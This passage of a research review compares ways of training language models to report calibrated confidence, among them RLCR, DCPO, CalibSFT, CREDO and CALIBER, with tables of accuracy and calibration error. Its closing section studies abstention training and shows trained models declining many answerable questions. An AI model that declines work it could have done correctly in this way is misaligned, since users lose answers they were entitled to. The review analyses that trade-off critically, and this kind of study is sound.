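| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The model trained on HotpotQA with ordinary RLVR must have stated almost 100% confidence every time, because its ECE equals its error rate and its AUROC is exactly at chance. Its ECE in the training domain still fell during training, since it answered more questions correctly. Ordinary training raised ECE only on tests outside that domain.

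RLCR nearly eliminated miscalibration on HotpotQA and roughly halved it elsewhere, but the remaining gap there, 21 points on average, is large. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error often remains high outside the training domain.

The RLCR model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a figure, which alone could have caused the improvement. When the researchers had the RLVR model write the same kind of analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the benefit therefore came from the reward. Both models trained on the same questions and learned from failed attempts, so changing the reward can remove much of a model's overconfidence without changing the data. This comparison doesn't show whether filtering would cause overconfidence under a fixed reward.

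In mathematics, the analyses were often generic. Damani and colleagues tried to improve them by first fine-tuning the model on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. On other tasks, ECE fell to 0.18, but accuracy fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's. They suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget other skills.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues, who measured rising confidence under GRPO, argue that an overconfident model can't improve its accuracy and calibration with the same update. Their argument concerns one problem at a time. They define the model's confidence as the average over all the attempts it might write, so training can lower it by making confident attempts rarer. They also assume a positive covariance between confidence and correctness, meaning that right attempts tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Making confident attempts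 rarer then makes right answers rarer too. Formally, they measure how far the two updates point in the same direction and obtain

agreement between updates = −(slope of calibration loss) × covariance

The slope is positive when confidence exceeds accuracy, so the agreement is negative. The assumption is mild because it holds whenever the model's confidence gives any information about which attempts succeed.

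However, the proof has a gap because it treats accuracy as fixed, and calibration error depends on accuracy as well as confidence. Suppose a model is right in half its attempts, with 90% confidence in the right ones and 80% in the wrong ones. Its average confidence is 85%, so it is 35 points overconfident. If it becomes right in 60% of attempts, with the same confidence in right and wrong ones, its average confidence rises to 86%, but its overconfidence shrinks to 26 points. Raising accuracy improves calibration here, although the covariance is positive.

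This holds generally for squared error. Once the change in accuracy is included, the covariance in the formula becomes

covariance − p(1 − p)

where p is the pass rate. The covariance equals p(1 − p) multiplied by the difference between average confidence in right and wrong attempts. That difference can't exceed 1, so the expression is never positive and the conflict disappears. Ma and colleagues' result applies only if training treats the current accuracy as a fixed target. It also doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' proof, which concerns the best final behaviour rather than the direction of each step.

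Sharing one reward can still harm learning, because a poor confidence figure can cause training to penalize correct reasoning. If a group contains eight right answers, seven given with 90% confidence and one with 20%, RLCR gives the seven a reward of 0.99 each and the other 0.36, which is below the group mean of 0.91. GRPO then makes every token of that attempt less likely, including its correct reasoning.

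### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues' Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO) avoids this problem by splitting each response in two. The reasoning and answer tokens receive an advantage based only on correctness. The confidence tokens receive an advantage based on the gap between the stated confidence and a target, which is the average of the group's success rate and the attempt's own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If two of a group's eight attempts succeed, the target is (0.25 + 1)/2 = 62.5% for a right attempt and 12.5% for a wrong one.

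On five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO gave Qwen3-8B an average accuracy of 60.8%, compared with 60.4% for GRPO. The model's ECE fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128 with DCPO. RLCR's ECE was almost as low, at 0.139, but its accuracy was 56.5%. When Ma and colleagues removed the reward separation from DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. This result is better evidence for separate rewards than the covariance argument is.

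They prove that a strictly proper scoring rule leads to calibrated confidence, but their confidence reward uses the absolute gap, which isn't strictly proper. The expected gap is smallest when the model reports the median target instead of the mean. If the model can't distinguish its right attempts from its wrong ones in the group above, it does best by reporting 12.5%, half its true pass rate. The good results suggest that this matters less in practice, perhaps because the model can partly distinguish them.

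### How much accuracy does RLCR lose?

Several groups have trained their own RLCR models as baselines, so their results can be compared with those of Damani and colleagues. Such baselines appear in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) and the confidence-margin study by Wang, Zuo and colleagues. Each cell gives accuracy with ordinary reinforcement learning, then with RLCR.

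| Study | Model | Training domain | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0% → 62.1% | 53.9% → 56.2% |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% → 72.7% | 52.5% → 50.9% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 60.4% → 56.5% | – |
| Wang, Zuo and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.1% → 61.0% | 47.6% → 37.6% (GPQA) |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 64.2% → 65.3% | 43.9% → 44.0% |
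| Finlay and colleagues | Command R7B | 78.9% → 78.6% | 38.6% → 38.7% (GPQA) |
| Finlay and colleagues | North Mini Code, 30B | 83.3% → 82.6% | 59.9% → 42.8% (GPQA) |

In the training domain, RLCR lowered accuracy by about a point or less in every study except Ma and colleagues', which reported a 3.9-point loss. Most of that loss comes from the choice of comparison. The GRPO model scored 60.4% when it only answered and 57.4% when the prompt also asked for its confidence, as RLCR's prompt does. Compared with the second score, RLCR lost 0.9 points, though the GRPO model had never been trained to state confidence and may have been at a disadvantage. With Qwen3-14B, RLCR scored lower than GRPO on all five benchmarks, averaging 59.8% against 64.3%, so changing the comparison doesn't remove the loss entirely.

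RLCR's reward formula suggests that any loss of accuracy should be worst on hard problems. When stated confidence equals the pass rate p, a right answer earns 2p more reward than a wrong one, whereas under ordinary RLVR the difference is always 1. At a pass rate of 10%, RLCR's difference is just 0.2, a weak incentive to find the rare correct solution. Compared with the GRPO model that stated its confidence, Ma and colleagues' RLCR model was worse on the two AIME contests and better on the three easier benchmarks. But each AIME contest has only 30 problems, and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of rewards would cancel much of the effect of the smaller difference.

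Ma and colleagues started from the same model and drew on the same collection of mathematics problems as Wang, Luo and colleagues, but accuracy fell in one study and rose in the other. Their training setups differed in several ways, including the cap on response length (3,000 tokens for Ma and colleagues, 8,192 for Wang, Luo and colleagues), and nobody has isolated which difference explains the opposite results. Wang, Zuo and colleagues varied the weight on the calibration penalty and found that it traded accuracy against calibration, with no consistent gain in both.

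The large losses on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, are more worrying than the small ones in mathematics. Finlay and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model scored 54.0% on GPQA before any calibration training and 42.8% after RLCR. But four other ways of training confidence in the same study, none of which used separate rewards for reasoning and confidence tokens, left accuracy between 55.7% and 61.4%. So the loss came from something about RLCR or that particular run, and confidence can be trained without such a loss.

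### Learning from failures without imitating them

RLCR can only adjust confidence figures that the model writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled three open models and found that fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%, even though many were wrong. They prove that the training signal for each figure is proportional to how often the model writes it.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence in 99 attempts out of 100 and 20% in the other. The expected update to the model's score for saying "20%" is about 0.004, before multiplying by the learning rate. If the model used both figures equally often, the update would be about 0.103, or 25 times as large. A model that starts out nearly always confident therefore gets little training in expressing doubt. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1 points lower on one mathematics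 benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

Their solution, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning:

1. The model makes 50 attempts at each of 36,915 mathematics problems.
2. Each attempt gets a confidence target, halfway between the problem's success rate and the attempt's own outcome.
3. The developer selects equal numbers of attempts for every target from 0% to 100%.
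4. Right attempts train the model's reasoning, answer and confidence. Wrong attempts train only its confidence.

For a problem solved in 10 of 50 attempts, each right attempt has a confidence target of 60% and each wrong one has a target of 10%. Across all 50 attempts, the targets average 20%, which is the pass rate. In step 4, the model reads a whole failed attempt but isn't trained to write it, much as masking lets an agent see a poor step without copying it. A right attempt never has a target below 51%, even on a problem solved only once in 50 attempts, so every lower target comes from a wrong attempt. Half of the 100 possible targets belong to wrong attempts, and each target has 349 examples, so half of the 34,900 examples are failures.

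These are the averages over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight benchmarks outside mathematics.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, elsewhere | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
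| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT alone cut ECE by more than half in mathematics while accuracy barely changed, so imitation training can include thousands of failed attempts without making the model much less accurate. Outside mathematics, it lowered ECE but also AUROC, so the model seems to have become less confident in general without learning which answers to doubt. Because confidence targets, balanced sampling and failed attempts were all added at once, this comparison can't show how much the failed attempts contributed.

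The improvement over plain RLCR may also come partly from training on unsolved problems. Wang, Luo and colleagues ran RLCR with DAPO's dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose attempts all fail, so RLCR couldn't learn from them. CalibSFT restored some of that signal, because its examples with a target of 0% come from problems that the model failed in all 50 attempts. This can't be the whole explanation, because CalibSFT also halved the ECE of another method, C3RL, which they trained without dynamic sampling.

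Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, blame the practice of writing confidence as text. They found that reported figures clustered on a handful of values even after RLCR or DCPO, so right and wrong answers often shared the same figure. Their method, CREDO, reserves two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and calculates

confidence = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low))

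If the model gives the two tokens probabilities of 3% and 1%, its confidence is 75%, the first token's share of the total. Training can adjust this number directly, whereas a sampled figure has to improve by trial and error. Fan and colleagues report better accuracy and calibration in mathematics and programming than earlier methods achieved. But the number doesn't appear in the answer, so a user would have to get it from software.

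### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay and colleagues argue that confidence stated before an attempt and confidence stated after it need different training targets, because only the second can take the finished answer into account. In their method, CALIBER, the model states its confidence, reasons, answers, and then states its confidence again. Training compares the first statement with the success rate across the whole group of attempts, and the second with the outcome of that attempt.

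The in-advance figure was hard to train alongside the rest. Every attempt in a group has the same target, so if the model always writes similar figures, the rewards for those figures hardly differ and the other rewards dominate. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained the in-advance figure alone for the first 400 of 500 steps in the 7-billion-parameter model and the first 100 of 500 in the 30-billion-parameter one.

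The table gives average confidence before and after reasoning. BigMathDigits comes from the same collection as the training problems, while TriviaQA and SimpleQA test factual knowledge.

| Test | Answer | 7B, before → after | 30B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | Right | 78.5% → 83.5% | 93.6% → 86.8% |
| BigMathDigits | Wrong | 62.6% → 54.5% | 91.2% → 64.6% |
| GPQA | Right | 52.8% → 46.6% | 89.0% → 64.8% |
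| GPQA | Wrong | 51.0% → 40.8% | 88.8% → 50.4% |
| TriviaQA | Right | 64.1% → 81.3% | 89.9% → 79.7% |
| TriviaQA | Wrong | 51.4% → 54.0% | 88.5% → 52.5% |
| SimpleQA | Right | 42.9% → 46.8% | 87.8% → 53.4% |
| SimpleQA | Wrong | 37.2% → 33.9% | 87.6% → 44.3% |

On every test, reasoning widened the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. In one example, the smaller model had to find how many people each flu patient infects if one case becomes 196 after two rounds. It began with 80% confidence and set up the wrong equation. When it found that no whole number solved the equation, it still answered 14 (the correct answer is 13) but lowered its confidence to 30%, which gave the user reason to doubt the answer.

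The in-advance estimates are much less encouraging. The larger model gave itself roughly a 90% chance on every test, but it was right 82% of the time on BigMathDigits and 5% on SimpleQA. Outside mathematics, it was almost equally confident in advance on questions it got right and questions it got wrong. The smaller model could tell these apart on mathematics and trivia, but it also greatly overestimated its chances on SimpleQA. It may have done better because it was trained for longer on the in-advance estimate alone.

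Finlay and colleagues' calibration scores use only the confidence given after the answer. On BigMathDigits, CALIBER had an ECE of 0.028 in the smaller model and 0.022 in the larger one, compared with 0.092 and 0.029 for RLCR. Its accuracy was 0.9 points lower than ordinary RLVR's in the smaller model and 1.6 points lower in the larger one. The ECE figures are probably slightly optimistic for every method, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which checkpoint to report. On GPQA, which they did not use to choose checkpoints, the larger model's ECE was 0.025 with CALIBER, 0.130 with RLCR and 0.400 with RLVR.

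To test whether matching the targets mattered, they swapped the two. With the swapped targets, both models had higher ECE on all three tests outside the training domain. The smaller model had slightly lower ECE on BigMathDigits, so the benefit of matching appeared mainly on unfamiliar questions.

### When trained confidence measures consistency

Better scores on new benchmarks don't show what a model's confidence is tracking. Yax and colleagues (2026) trained ten models to predict their own accuracy. The models' confidence tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on other questions it tracked how consistent their answers were.

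Consistency and correctness often go together, so the difference is easy to miss. But confidence that tracks consistency would reveal only scattered errors, not the settled misconceptions that Deng and colleagues found in their mathematics model. Users have most reason to worry about these misconceptions, because asking the model again produces the same wrong answer.

Training on failures may not by itself teach a model to doubt wrong answers that it gives consistently. If most of the wrong answers in the training data vary from one attempt to the next, the model can lower its loss considerably by learning that disagreement among its answers predicts error. This shortcut raises the loss only when the model confidently repeats the same error, and the model also has to recognise similar errors in subjects where it has seen no labelled failures.

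### The cost of training a model to decline

Developers can also directly train a model to decide whether to answer, as in the experiments that added unanswerable questions to the training data. *DeclineCraft* (2026) found that this abstention training moved models along a trade-off, and that the trained models attempted far fewer answerable questions.

This training may have made the models more cautious without improving their discrimination, as Li and Gu's self-distillation seems to have done. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, but it declines 25 because it has strong doubts, and it would have got 20 of those wrong. If training teaches it to decline at milder doubts too, it might decline 65, of which it would have got 35 wrong. Its errors would fall from 20 to 5, but its right answers would also fall from 55 to 30, and it would be no better at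 telling which answers are wrong. An evaluation that counts only errors, or only refusals of unanswerable questions, would not show the loss of right answers.

A stated probability leaves that choice to the user. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the user can ignore anything below 90%, while someone brainstorming can accept 20%. But the threshold works only if the probabilities are as well calibrated on the user's questions as they were in training. Damani and colleagues measured an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy outside the training domain. With a gap that size, an answer marked 90% might have closer to a 70% chance of being right.
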